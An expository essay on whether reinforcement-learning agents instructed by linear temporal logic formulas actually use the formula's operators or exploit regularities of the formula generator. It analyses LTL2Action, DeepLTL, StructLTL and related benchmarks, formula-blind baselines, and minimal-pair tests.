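# Do agents instructed in temporal logic read the formula, or the habits of the program that generated it?

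## Agents that take a temporal-logic formula as their instruction

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of events. A formula can express, for example, that something eventually happens, that something never happens, or that one condition holds until another is met. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs. More recently, researchers have also used it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent receives an LTL formula as its instruction, along with observations of its surroundings. A single policy, the learned rule that turns those inputs into an action, has to handle any formula the agent is given.

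Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give two reasons for preferring a formal language to English. Its meaning is unambiguous, and its grammar is compact enough for a program to write enormous numbers of training instructions, each with its reward attached. Generating instructions this way can make test scores hard to interpret, because the program that samples random formulas (the generator) usually supplies the test tasks as well as the training tasks. An agent may then score well because its behaviour follows the meaning of each formula, or because the generator's output is regular enough that a simpler strategy works just as well.

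### The language

The smallest unit of an LTL formula is a proposition, which stands for a basic event such as "the agent is on a red square" and is true or false at each time step. Operators build larger formulas out of propositions.

| Operator | Symbol | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| not | ¬ | The oven is not on. |
| and | ∧ | The oven is on and its door is shut. |
| or | ∨ | The timer is ringing or the cake is burning. |
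| next | ○ or X | One tick of the clock from now, the oven light is on. |
| until | U | The oven door stays shut until the timer rings. |
| eventually | ◇ or F | The timer rings at some point. |
| always | □ or G | The smoke alarm is silent at every moment. |

Only "until" needs a careful definition. A sequence satisfies "φ until ψ" from step i onwards exactly when ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. So if the timer never rings, the sentence about the oven door is false, however long the door stays shut. If the timer is already ringing at the first step, the sentence is true whether the door is open or shut. The sentence doesn't constrain what happens after the ring. Similarly, an agent told to "avoid K until you reach J" no longer has to avoid K once it reaches J.

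"Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ", so "next" and "until" are the only temporal operators that need their own rules.

### From formula to reward

An agent can follow a formula about red squares only if something connects the symbol "red" to the world. The labelling function makes this connection by taking the current state of the environment and returning the set of propositions true in it. Researchers usually supply this function ready-made and free of error. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite that reimplements six methods from the field, lists an accurate labelling function with privileged access to the environment's state among the assumptions that all six share. The agent still has to learn what a red square looks like in its own observations, but it never has to judge whether it has reached one.

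LTL2Action computes the reward from these labels. The agent gets +1 as soon as its history guarantees that the formula is satisfied, −1 as soon as its history guarantees a violation, and 0 at every other step. The episode ends when the agent gets +1 or −1. The only nonzero reward it can earn in finite time is therefore +1 for "eventually red" and −1 for "always not blue". For "always eventually green" it can earn neither, because no finite history determines whether the formula is satisfied, so formulas of that kind give the agent nothing to learn from.

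There is a complication. Whether stepping on green deserves a reward may depend on whether the agent stepped on red twenty moves earlier, so the policy would seem to need a memory. Vaezipoor and colleagues remove the need with progression, an older technique from planning that rewrites the formula after each step so that only what remains to be done is left. A proposition progresses to "true" if the labelling function reports it and to "false" otherwise; "not" and "and" pass the operation on to their parts; "next φ" becomes φ. The rule for "until" is

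prog(φ until ψ) = prog(ψ) or (prog(φ) and (φ until ψ)),

and for "eventually ψ" it shrinks to "prog(ψ) or eventually ψ".

The instruction "eventually (red and eventually green)" means go to red and afterwards to green. If the agent's first move puts it on a bare square, "red" becomes false, which makes the whole bracket false, and the rule returns "false or eventually (red and eventually green)", which is equivalent to the original formula. A green square would change nothing either. When the agent steps on red, "red" becomes true, "eventually green" stays as it was, and the rule returns "eventually green, or eventually (red and eventually green)". Any way of satisfying the second half also satisfies the first, so a simplifier (LTL2Action uses the software library Spot) reduces the formula to "eventually green". When the agent reaches green, the formula becomes "true" and the agent receives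 its reward of +1.

Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy given only the current state and the progressed formula earns as much reward as the best policy given the entire history. Progression also does some of the work one might otherwise credit to the network. After the visit to red, the network's input is "eventually green", exactly as if green had been the whole task from the start. Hand-written code keeps track of the order, so the network only has to pick out what comes first.

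Many later systems convert the formula into an automaton, an equivalent finite-state machine that changes state or stays where it is with each new set of true propositions. For "avoid K until you reach J, then reach C", four states are enough: waiting for J, waiting for C, done, and failed. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) uses Büchi automata, which also cover endless tasks because they accept an infinite sequence if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. A depth-first search lists the paths from the current state to a cycle containing an accepting state. For each transition on a path, the code collects the observations that advance the machine along it and those that would send it elsewhere. This produces a reach-avoid sequence, a list of subgoals, each with something to reach next and things to avoid on the way. The example becomes "reach J, avoid K" and then "reach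 C, avoid nothing". An alternative such as "reach J or C" remains a single subgoal that either letter fulfils. Where the automaton offers several paths through different states, as for "reach J and C in either order", the search returns several sequences, and the agent follows the one with the highest learned value estimate. The policy trains on random reach-avoid sequences and never receives a formula.

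Progression, automaton construction and search together form a symbolic front end, hand-written code that processes the formula before the neural network receives any input.

### A running example

LTL2Action is a good case to study because its network receives the formula's operators and symbols themselves, with little processing beforehand. At the start of each training episode, the generator samples a formula. At every step, the event detectors identify which propositions are true, progression rewrites the formula, and Spot simplifies it. The code then converts the formula into a syntax tree, with one node for each operator or proposition and edges from each operand to its operator.

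A graph neural network turns this tree into a vector. Each node starts with a code for its own symbol and repeatedly updates its vector from those of its children. After eight rounds, the vector at the root represents the whole formula. The network has separate weights for the left and right sides of a two-place operator. Without them, "K until J" and "J until K" would produce the same vector, and the policy could not learn to tell them apart. With them, the vectors can differ, but the policy may still not use the difference. Parts of the formula more than eight edges below the root do not affect the vector. Vaezipoor and colleagues encountered trees larger than that and saw no harm. They attributed this partly to progression, which keeps the formulas short, and partly to the tendency of the most urgent part of a task to be near the root.

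A second network encodes the agent's observation, and a third takes both vectors and chooses an action. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm, adjusts all three networks to raise the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Most experiments with this system take place in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice, so 24 of the 49 squares carry a letter. The letters are the propositions. The agent moves one square at a time in the four compass directions and sees the whole grid, centred on its own position. An episode lasts at most 75 steps, and each step of delay takes 6 per cent off the eventual reward. In Jackermeier and colleagues' implementation, the grid wraps around at the edges, and a letter is true only while the agent stands on it, so two letters are never true together. Their program redraws the layout every episode and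 rejects any in which some square cannot be reached without crossing a letter.

ZoneEnv, the continuous counterpart, is a walled plane with eight circular zones placed at random, two in each of four colours. The agent is a simulated point robot that steers and accelerates. Instead of a map, it has lidar readings of how near the zones of each colour are in each direction. The colours are the propositions, and an episode can run to 1,000 steps. The agent must learn to drive as well as to follow instructions, so weakness in either skill can cause a failure.

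LTL2Action performs poorly by current standards. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it on the hand-picked finite tasks of the JAXOLOTL suite, where its success rates were 42 per cent in LetterWorld and 43 per cent in ZoneEnv, compared with 99 and 100 per cent for the best of the six methods. However, several of its successors give the network much less of the formula.

### What would count as reading

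A trained policy reads a formula, in the sense used here, if its behaviour depends on the operators and arrangement that give the formula its meaning. It may instead satisfy a formula it has not met before by relying only on surface regularities, which are simpler features that happen to correlate with the right behaviour in the generator's output. At the opposite extreme from full reading, a formula-blind policy acts the same whatever the formula. Between these extremes is a wide range of partial readers, which use some features of the formula, such as which symbols occur in it, and ignore the others. One example is the myopic policy, which acts on the next subgoal and disregards everything after it.

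A policy that receives the whole formula, or something equivalent, may not learn to use it. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removes all green zones for the rest of the episode, so an agent that still has to reach green must avoid purple. Two myopic methods levelled off at 70.0 and 66.9 per cent success. SemLTL, whose policy receives information about the entire task, levelled off at 67.5 per cent. This suggests that its policy had not learned to exploit that information.

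The cleanest way to test whether an agent reads its formula is with a minimal pair, two formulas that differ in one operator or one swap of symbols and require different behaviour. To test order, the pair can be "eventually (red and eventually green)" and "eventually (green and eventually red)". These have the same symbols, operators and formula shape, which is what remains when blanks replace the propositions. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) repeats a parallel example that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous: anyone with the right rules for understanding "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". A policy reads order if, from the same position in the same layout, it heads for red first under the first formula and green first under the second. Success rate is an insensitive measure of this, because a policy that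 reads only part of the formula and alternates between the two colours, nearest first, satisfies either formula by its third visit and loses only time. Formulas with avoidance give a more sensitive test, because visiting the wrong symbol first ends the episode with −1. The wrong symbol is K under "(not K) until J" and J under "(not J) until K".

Negation is trickier than it looks. A policy that overlooked the "not" and treated K as one more destination would soon fail. But consider a policy that picks out J as the destination and then steers clear of every other letter on the grid. The layout check in JAXOLOTL's LetterWorld guarantees that such a route exists, so this policy could satisfy "(not K) until J" every time without its behaviour depending on K in the least. It pays for that only in detours. Evidence of reading negation therefore has to include both halves of a contrast. In a layout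 where the shortest way to J runs across a K, the policy should go round when the instruction is "(not K) until J" and go straight across when it is "(not H) until J". (Simply striking out the "not" would make a poor test. "K until J" obliges the agent to be standing on a K from the very first step, which it can hardly ever arrange.)

Compositional understanding is a larger claim, and researchers disagree about what it means. According to the textbook principle, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out that this principle is empty on its own, since even a dictionary that lists every sentence as a single unit satisfies it. They break the idea into separate behavioural tests, three of which apply to LTL. Systematicity is the ability to handle known parts in new combinations,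 so someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Productivity is success on inputs longer than any in training. Substitutivity is behaving the same way when a part is replaced by a synonym, which in LTL would mean acting alike on "always not K" and "not eventually K".

The working definition of compositional understanding is systematicity. A policy understands a part of LTL compositionally if it acts correctly on known symbols and operators in combinations withheld from its training. If K has only ever been something to reach and H only something to avoid, the policy should manage "avoid K until you reach H" at the first attempt. Neither of the other two tests can replace this one. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* notes that productivity alone does not imply systematic composition, and in a system like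 LTL2Action the simplifier may turn two synonymous formulas into one before they reach the network.

The definition is deliberately about behaviour. Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn also required internal representations that have parts and structure, with operations sensitive to that structure. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack systematic compositionality of the human kind. An agent could meet the behavioural standard without settling that dispute. Hupkes and colleagues also note that any model that generalises beyond its training data must have learned some rule for recombining parts. The useful question about a partial reader is therefore whether its rule is the right one.

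### Why fresh formulas do not settle it

The standard evaluation in this field draws new formulas from the generator that wrote the training set. Vaezipoor and colleagues used two families of tasks, one with over 970 million possible formulas and the other with more than 5 × 10³⁹, so most test formulas were very probably new to the agent. Their graph-network agent averaged a total reward of 0.98 on the first family and 1.0 on the second, out of a maximum of 1. No agent can have memorised 10³⁹ answers, so the result shows generalisation of some sort.

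Testing a network on more data from the same source as its training data can't always show which rule it learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and no number of further pictures from the same source could have distinguished them.

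A formula generator can let an agent succeed without understanding the whole formula. The avoidance formulas in LTL2Action, for instance, all come from the pattern "(not this) until that", so an agent could learn to treat the first symbol as a hazard and the second as a destination, and perform well without learning what "not" or "until" contributes. Each new avoidance formula would reinforce this habit because it follows the same pattern.

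Research on language has already shown how large the gap can be. Hupkes and colleagues describe how neural networks in 2018 performed on SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands. The networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences or combining words they had learned only in isolation. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), who build LTL agents, write in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that existing approaches often struggle to capture the logical and temporal structure of their instructions. They make this claim to motivate their own new encoder, so it is more informed opinion than measurement.

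A test can show whether an agent reads the formula or relies on the generator's habits only if it breaks the link between those habits and the right answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this problem for robots that follow spoken-style commands. The intended policy chooses its action from the commanded task and the relevant part of the scene, while a shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the command. As long as each cue appears with its usual task, both policies do the same thing. To distinguish them, a test can pair the cue for one task with the command for another, then count attempts at the cue's task separately from other failures. With LTL, the cue is part of the instruction itself, namely which symbol fills which slot, so the test needs formulas that the generator would never produce.

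## What the formula generators leave predictable

A generator's sampling rules determine which formulas it never produces. Vaezipoor and colleagues publish their rules in full, as one small grammar for each of their two families of tasks. Each grammar starts with a placeholder and keeps replacing placeholders with permitted patterns until only letters and operators remain.

| | Partially-ordered tasks | Avoidance tasks |
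|---|---|---|
| Formula | one or more sequences joined by "and" | one or more sequences joined by "and" |
| Sequence | "eventually (term and sequence)" or "eventually term" | "(not letter) until (letter and sequence)" or "(not letter) until letter" |
| Term | one letter (probability 0.75) or "letter or letter" (0.25) | does not occur |
| Sequences per formula | 1 to 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Stages per sequence | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
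| Same letter twice in a formula | allowed | not allowed |

In LetterWorld, one partially-ordered training task is "eventually ((A or B) and eventually C), and eventually (C and eventually D)", which gives the agent two ordered lists that it can work through in parallel. One avoidance task is "(not A) until (K and ((not H) until J))", a single sequence of two stages. In ZoneEnv, the avoidance tasks have only one sequence of one or two stages, because longer sequences produced a reward too rarely.

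Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that an agent cannot fail a partially-ordered task. The other consequences below, and the scores predicted from them, are inferences from the published rules, not experimental results. They assume that the generator picks each number in a range equally often.

### Consequences of the two grammars

Partially-ordered tasks contain no "not", so no move can make the formula impossible to satisfy, and the agent never receives the reward of −1. An agent that ignores the formula and keeps touring the grid will eventually reach the letters in the required order. It fails only if it runs out of its 75 steps. On a closed loop through all 49 squares, the nearer of a letter's two copies is about 16 steps ahead on average (49 divided by 3), so a sequence of five single letters takes about 82 steps. Most shorter sequences fit within the limit.

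Finding the fastest solution is much harder, and Vaezipoor and colleagues note that it is computationally intractable for most of these tasks. In this family, the order of the letters therefore mainly affects how quickly the agent finishes, so a score that accounts for speed is more informative than a success rate. With the 6 per cent discount per step, finishing at step 20 scores 0.29 and finishing at step 60 scores 0.02.

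In avoidance tasks, "not" appears on the left of every "until" and nowhere else. The formula's shape therefore determines all its operators, and the agent only has to find out which letter goes in each position.

The ban on repeated letters excludes more formulas than it needs to. Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced it to exclude conflicts such as "(not A) until A". They say this formula cannot be satisfied, but under their own definition of "until" it forbids A only before the agent first reaches A, so it means the same as "eventually A". In environments where A and B never hold at once, real deadlocks include "(not A) until B" together with "(not B) until A", and the single sequence "(not C) until (A and ((not A) until B))", which forbids A at the step where it requires A. The ban excludes these deadlocks, but it also excludes many solvable formulas in which the goal of one sequence is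 the hazard of another, so the agent never has to work out which sequence to advance first.

Stepping on an inner hazard is also less serious than it looks, because of how "until" is defined. When an agent following "(not A) until (K and ((not H) until J))" reaches K, progression returns "((not H) until J), or the original formula", since the agent could still start again from a later visit to K. If it then steps on H, the first half becomes false and the original formula is left. The agent has lost time and must return to a K, but it has not failed. It gets −1 only if it also steps on A. Misreading an inner hazard therefore lowers success rates only slightly.

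Vaezipoor and colleagues report over 970 million possible avoidance tasks in LetterWorld. (Counting from the grammar gives about 1.02 billion, or 510 million if swapping the two sequences does not make a new task.) Ignoring the order of the sequences, these tasks have only nine shapes. Three have a single sequence of one, two or three stages, and six combine two sequences. Even the rarest shape comes up about once in 18 episodes, so a new formula from this generator is a familiar shape with new letters.

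Many test formulas also appear in training. One sample in six has the form "(not a) until b", and only 132 such formulas exist. Jackermeier and Abate train for 15 million steps, which they describe as in line with previous work. If each episode runs to the 75-step limit, that is 200,000 episodes, and the generator would produce each of the 132 formulas about 250 times. ZoneEnv has even fewer possible formulas. Its four colours, without repeats, allow only 36 avoidance tasks, 12 with one stage and 24 with two, so random test samples there repeat the training formulas.

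### Four policies that ignore part of the formula

To see what these regularities allow, imagine four policies that navigate perfectly but use different amounts of the formula:

- The formula-blind tour walks round the whole grid again and again.
- The set-of-symbols reader visits the letters that occur in the formula, nearest first, and keeps repeating the round.
- The next-step reader takes two lists from the outermost part of the current formula: letters to reach now and letters to avoid now. It heads for the nearest letter on the first list, goes round any others on the second, and ignores everything nested deeper.
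- The position reader uses everything except the word "not". It treats whatever stands to the left of an "until" as a hazard, and hazards take priority over goals.

On "(not a) until b", the tour succeeds half the time, because the layout is random and it is equally likely to reach a or b first. With two sequences, it must reach the right letter first in both, which happens a quarter of the time. Further stages can only lower these odds, so its success rate on avoidance tasks is at most three in eight. The set-of-symbols reader has the same upper limit, because it can identify a and b as relevant but not which one is the goal.

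The next-step reader succeeds on every avoidance task, given enough time. Because no letter occurs twice, its two lists never overlap, and it can safely visit the open goals in any order. Its routes may be longer than necessary, since it doesn't plan beyond the current stage. The position reader performs exactly as well as a policy that reads the whole formula, including in speed.

LTL2Action's average total reward of 0.98 on avoidance tasks therefore rules out the first two policies but is consistent with the other two.

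A formula that separates the next-step reader from the position reader has to break the generator's rules. Start with "((not a) until b) and ((not c) until d)", which the generator can produce, and replace d with a:

((not a) until b) and ((not c) until a)

The first half forbids a until the agent has reached b. The second half requires a and forbids c until the agent reaches it. Before the replacement, the agent could visit its two goals in either order. Now it has to reach b and then a, avoiding c throughout.

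The tour succeeds only if it meets b first, a second and c last, which is one of six equally likely orders. The set-of-symbols reader cannot distinguish the three letters, so it also succeeds one time in six. The next-step reader lists b and a as goals, and a and c as hazards. If a is nearer than b, it goes straight to a and gets −1. The position reader sees that a is both a goal and a hazard, so it goes to b first. Progression then reduces the formula to "(not c) until a", which the position reader can also satisfy.

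| Policy | Partially-ordered tasks | Avoidance tasks | ((not a) until b) and ((not c) until a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-blind tour | succeeds given time, but long sequences often exceed 75 steps | at most 3 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Set-of-symbols reader | succeeds given time, usually sooner than the tour | at most 3 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Next-step reader | succeeds, sometimes by a longer route | succeeds, sometimes by a longer route | 1 in 2 |
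| Position reader | same as a full reader | same as a full reader | succeeds |

This formula tests reading only if the network has to work out the conflict itself. In DeepLTL, the automaton and the search would turn the formula into "reach b, avoid a and c" followed by "reach a, avoid c" before the network received anything. Even the myopic baseline in LTL2Action uses symbolic code to check each letter against the whole formula, and the policy receives the result: reaching the letter would make progress, have no effect or make the formula unsatisfiable. At the start, the policy would therefore receive a marked as a letter that makes this formula unsatisfiable.

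In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) present the SemLTL system and test it on a formula with a similar conflict, "eventually red, and (not red) until (green and eventually orange)". The agent has to reach green before red. They retrained LTL2Action for comparison, and it succeeded on 15 per cent of attempts at this task, against 53 and 61 per cent on two other ZoneEnv tasks that also join their parts with "and" but have no such conflict. This is what one would expect from a policy that had never needed to compare goals with hazards, but the three tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

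### Environments where "not" can matter

None of the formulas so far can expose the position reader. That would take an "until" whose left side has no "not". The generators leave out such formulas, with good reason, because training on them would mostly punish the agent whatever it did. In LetterWorld the agent has to move at every step, so it can hardly ever satisfy "a until b" by staying on an a until it reaches a b. In practice it can satisfy the formula only if a b lies next to its starting square, which happens in about one layout in six, and even then a plays no part in the solution. In ZoneEnv the coloured zones never overlap, so an agent moving between them normally crosses bare floor, where the formula becomes false.

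The contrast becomes possible when several propositions can be true together. Jackermeier and colleagues built such an environment, Warehouse, to test their system StructLTL. A simulated robot moves between three fixed regions (A, B and a door) and can pick up and put down crates and vases. There is one proposition for each region, one for carrying a crate and one for carrying a vase. When the robot carries a crate and a vase in region A, three propositions are true at once.

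One of their test formulas is

(not door) until (region A and ((not vase) until region B)).

The robot has to reach region A without entering the door region, and then go on to region B without carrying a vase. Removing the inner "not" gives a different task that is also achievable:

(not door) until (region A and (vase until region B)).

Now the robot must be holding a vase in region A and keep holding it until it reaches region B. The two formulas differ only in negation. The position reader treats the vase as a hazard in both, so it can satisfy the first but not the second.

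Jackermeier and colleagues did not test the second formula. Six of their ten finite Warehouse tasks do contain an "until" without a "not" on its left, such as "region B until (region B and not crate)", which requires the robot to stay in region B until it has put down the crate. These tasks still reveal little about how a network reads "until". StructLTL's network never receives that operator, because an automaton has already converted the formula into conditions to reach and avoid. LTL2Action's network does receive it, but Jackermeier and colleagues retrained that network on formulas in which every "until" had a "not" on its left.

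In their training tasks for Warehouse, "not" also matters outside the left side of "until". The generator samples conditions such as "crate and vase" and "crate and not vase", and either can be a goal. A policy that ignored "not" would confuse carrying both objects with carrying only the crate. This removes the regularity for negation within a single condition, but not for negation on the left of "until".

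### How later generators differ

DeepLTL trains on random reach-avoid sequences and assumes no particular distribution of formulas. This removes the nine shapes and the fixed position of "not", because the network receives neither shapes nor operators. The input format now carries the same information by putting what to reach and what to avoid in separate slots, so the network never has to interpret a negation. It still has to learn what each slot means for its actions, and a good score can show that it has learned this, but not that it can interpret "not".

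StructLTL also trains on random sequences, but each step contains Boolean conditions instead of lists of possible observations. In its version of ZoneEnv, training starts with a single colour to reach, then adds a second step, then colours to avoid. Later stages mix in disjunctions and tasks that require the agent to stay in a zone for 30 or 60 time steps. In those stages, a reach-avoid step has something to avoid only 70 per cent of the time, so the policy cannot learn that every goal comes with a hazard. No reach-avoid sequence in training has more than two steps, which is a new regularity.

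Abate and colleagues return to sampling formulas, using templates that become harder as the agent improves. In LetterWorld, training begins with "eventually a" and "(not a) until b". Once the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of its last 256 episodes, the generator may replace single letters with a choice of two, as in "(not (a or b)) until c". The last stage allows sequences of up to three steps and adds endless tasks, such as visiting several letters infinitely often while never touching certain others, so "not" now also appears directly under "always". In ZoneEnv, the templates also include "eventually always a", where "always" has no "not". The position of "always" still determines its meaning, though. Inside an "eventually" it marks a place to stay, and directly before a "not" it marks something to avoid throughout, so a policy could rely on that difference in nesting and ignore the word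 "not".

The formulas used to retrain LTL2Action in the same study are narrower than the original ones. In LetterWorld they contain one avoidance sequence of up to three stages, which reduces the nine shapes to three. They never contain "eventually", which appears in three of the four finite LetterWorld tasks that Abate and colleagues took from earlier work. A low score on those tasks may therefore reflect an operator missing from training as much as a general inability to read formulas. When Jackermeier and colleagues retrained LTL2Action for their StructLTL comparison, they found it important to include varied formulas from the early stages of training, because the network works directly on the syntax and needs exposure to every operator.

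Another kind of generator filters out infeasible tasks, which it can do without banning every repeated letter. GenZ-LTL, a myopic method, trains only on reach-avoid subgoals that the agent can achieve. But each training task is a single subgoal, so the policy never learns to order subgoals. The symbolic code sets the order at test time.

Larger test formulas do not necessarily remove the shortcuts. In one of Abate and colleagues' test families, three avoidance sequences of three stages each are joined by "or". Each stage has a goal letter and a hazard letter, which makes 18 slots for LetterWorld's 12 letters, so some letters have to repeat. But the agent needs to complete only one of the three sequences, so a letter can be a goal in one and a hazard in another without causing a conflict.

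Hand-written formulas depart furthest from the training distribution, but some of them also have easy solutions. Jackermeier and Abate give this LetterWorld example:

((a or b or c or d) implies eventually (e and eventually (f and eventually g))) until (h and eventually i).

If the agent touches a, b, c or d before reaching h, it has to visit e, f and g in order. An agent that avoids those four letters never triggers this requirement, and can go to h and then i. The position reader would do that, since it avoids everything to the left of the "until". Abate and colleagues' family of "reactive" finite tasks has the same loophole, and so does the ZoneEnv task "((green or red) implies ((not yellow) until purple)) until yellow" in the StructLTL tests. The agent can satisfy the ZoneEnv task by driving straight to yellow and keeping out of the other zones. LTL2Action scored 91 per cent on this task,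 its best result among the eight finite ZoneEnv tasks in that study. A task can only test whether a policy has learned the implication if the agent starts on a trigger or has no route round one.

The 18 finite tasks in the StructLTL suite contain no minimal pair. JAXOLOTL's test suites are also finite and chosen by hand, and Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge there that some of their results may depend on the task families they used.

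## Baselines without the formula, and environments where they must fail

A success rate of 90 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent could do without the formula. The best score a policy can get without seeing the formula is the floor for that set of tasks. Only performance above the floor can come from reading, and an agent that reads only part of the formula may achieve some or all of that gain.

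The floor, meaning the best score an agent can expect without the formula, depends on the tasks, the environment and the scoring. If almost any tour of the grid satisfies the formula in time, the floor is close to 100 per cent, and a perfect score is no evidence that the agent read the formula. If the agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, and only the formula shows which is right, the floor is 50 per cent when each door is equally likely to be the right one. Researchers can estimate the floor by training an agent without the formula, but the estimate will be too low if that agent learns badly. Sometimes they can calculate the floor from the rules of the task instead.

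### LTL2Action without the LTL

Vaezipoor and colleagues trained such an agent, called "No LTL", which sees the grid but never the formula. Its network keeps a memory between steps, so in principle it can track where it has been. They plot its discounted return during training on both task families in LetterWorld, averaged over 30 runs, and the agents that receive a progressed formula outperform it on both. They give no numerical scores for it and leave it out of their table of total rewards, so an estimate of the gap has to come from another source.

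For avoidance tasks, the rules determine the best average score a policy can get without reading the formula. Such a policy is as likely to touch a hazard first as a goal, so it cannot succeed more often than it fails. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, its average total reward cannot exceed 0, and it can get 0 by moving back and forth between empty squares. The graph-network agent's 0.98 is far above this baseline.

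Random moves are a poor substitute for this calculation. In an experiment with two-stage avoidance tasks, Vaezipoor and colleagues measured an average return of −0.374 for an agent that moved at random. A policy that had learned only to stay off the letters would beat that agent comfortably without reading the formula. The best formula-blind strategy also depends on the scoring. By success rate, it is to tour the grid, which satisfies at most three in eight avoidance tasks and violates many of the others.

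Partially-ordered tasks, which an agent cannot fail, need a measure that accounts for speed, such as discounted return. On "eventually a", for example, an agent that tours the grid and one that heads straight for the nearer copy of a both earn a total reward of 1, but their discounted returns average about 0.45 and 0.85.

The same thing happens with trained agents. On new partially-ordered tasks, three agents reached a total reward of 1.0: the graph-network agent, a version that reads the progressed formula as a string of symbols, and the myopic baseline. Their discounted returns were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.40, equivalent to finishing every task at about steps 12, 13 and 15. An agent that received the original formula without progression had a total reward of 0.87 but a discounted return of only 0.24.

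Discounted return also falls when an agent navigates badly, so a low value alone does not show that the agent reads the formula poorly. "No LTL" may also score below what an agent could achieve on these tasks without the formula. Its training algorithm carries error signals back through only the last four steps, which is short for learning to tour 49 squares without retracing. Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no improvement when they increased the number of steps, but they did not compare the baseline with a hand-written tour.

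### Agents that could read their instructions and did not

An agent can have full access to its instructions and still perform no better than one without them. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) found this with GATA, then a leading agent for TextWorld. TextWorld generates games in which the player reads descriptions and chooses from a list of commands. The instructions are in English, but the same comparison between agents with and without instructions can be made directly with LTL formulas.

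In the cooking games, the opening message tells the player to check a cookbook, which contains the recipe. The player earns a point for collecting each ingredient, completing each cutting or cooking step, preparing the meal and eating it, but none for opening the cookbook.

Tuli and colleagues trained some GATA agents on the normal games and others on games without the recipe text, the advice to check the cookbook or the reminders to pick up a knife before cutting. They compared the two groups at two levels of difficulty, with 20 and with 100 training games, and averaged three training runs each time. In all four comparisons, points and completion rates on 20 test games per level were largely the same with and without these instructions.

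Two groups can reach the same score in different ways, so equal scores alone would not prove that the first group ignored its instructions. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. They opened the cookbook in at most 3 of the 20 test games, so they usually never saw the recipe. When Tuli and colleagues forced them to open it on the first move, their scores did not improve. The researchers also found two errors in GATA's training code, but these do not explain the result. Correcting them raised GATA's scores considerably, and the comparison used the corrected version.

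A sample game suggests why the floor is so high. *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) prints the text of a game at the harder of the two levels, worth five points. The recipe is to chop and fry a red potato. The potato is on the kitchen counter next to the cookbook, and a knife is on the table. An agent in the habit of picking up food and chopping it could collect two of the five points without knowing the recipe. At this level, GATA's completion rate was only about half its share of the points, so the points score that earlier work had relied on made it look more capable than it was.

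Tuli and colleagues then built an agent that receives its instructions as LTL formulas. It gets a bonus for satisfying each formula, and the episode ends if it violates one, for example by not opening the cookbook when told to. This agent did much better than GATA. But when they removed both the bonus and the early ending, it stopped opening the cookbook and its performance fell to GATA's level. Giving the agent instructions in LTL was not enough without these training incentives.

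### When the last symbol decides the first move

One way to provide that reason is to make the agent's first move irreversible and have the right move depend on the end of the formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a small example with two rooms whose doors lock once the agent has entered. One room contains a blue and a red square, and the other contains a blue and a green square. The task is either "eventually (blue and eventually red)" or "eventually (blue and eventually green)", with equal probability.

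The next subgoal is blue in both cases and both rooms have a blue square, so a myopic policy has no basis for choosing a door. It succeeded half the time. A formula-blind policy has the same limit. LTL2Action, which receives the whole formula, obtained the maximum reward.

Abate and colleagues built a similar environment with one-way conveyor belts in place of doors. The agent has to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each of the two rooms has parcels but only one of the tools. Their SemLTL system quickly learned the best policy. They then removed the part of its input that indicates, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has come true. The remaining input described only the immediate effect of each proposition, and success fell to 50 per cent. The system still contained the whole formula, but the policy no longer received the information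 about the tool.

In JAXOLOTL, Jackermeier and colleagues stretched the distance between the first move and the symbol that decides it. In ConveyorWorldSimple-k, the agent steps onto one of two belts at the start and cannot get off. The formula lists k propositions to visit in order:

eventually (p₁ and eventually (p₂ and … eventually pₖ)).

All but the last are in the right order along both belts. The last is a or b with equal probability, and each is at the end of only one belt.

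With k = 1, the deciding proposition is also the next subgoal, so a myopic method can choose correctly. For every larger k, the two myopic methods, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, dropped to 50 per cent, the score of an agent that always takes the same belt. GCRL-LTL's planner considers complete sequences of subgoals, but the policy that chooses the movements receives only the current subgoal, and either belt leads to it. The methods that condition on the full task generally kept high success rates up to k = 32.

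This tests whether information gets through an encoder. At k = 32, the last letter is 63 edges below the root of the syntax tree. LTL2Action's original encoder passes information up only eight edges, and the agent has to choose a belt before progression has removed any of the formula, so beyond k = 4 the last letter could not have affected the choice. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that the number of message-passing rounds has to be large enough for the deepest formula in the task distribution.

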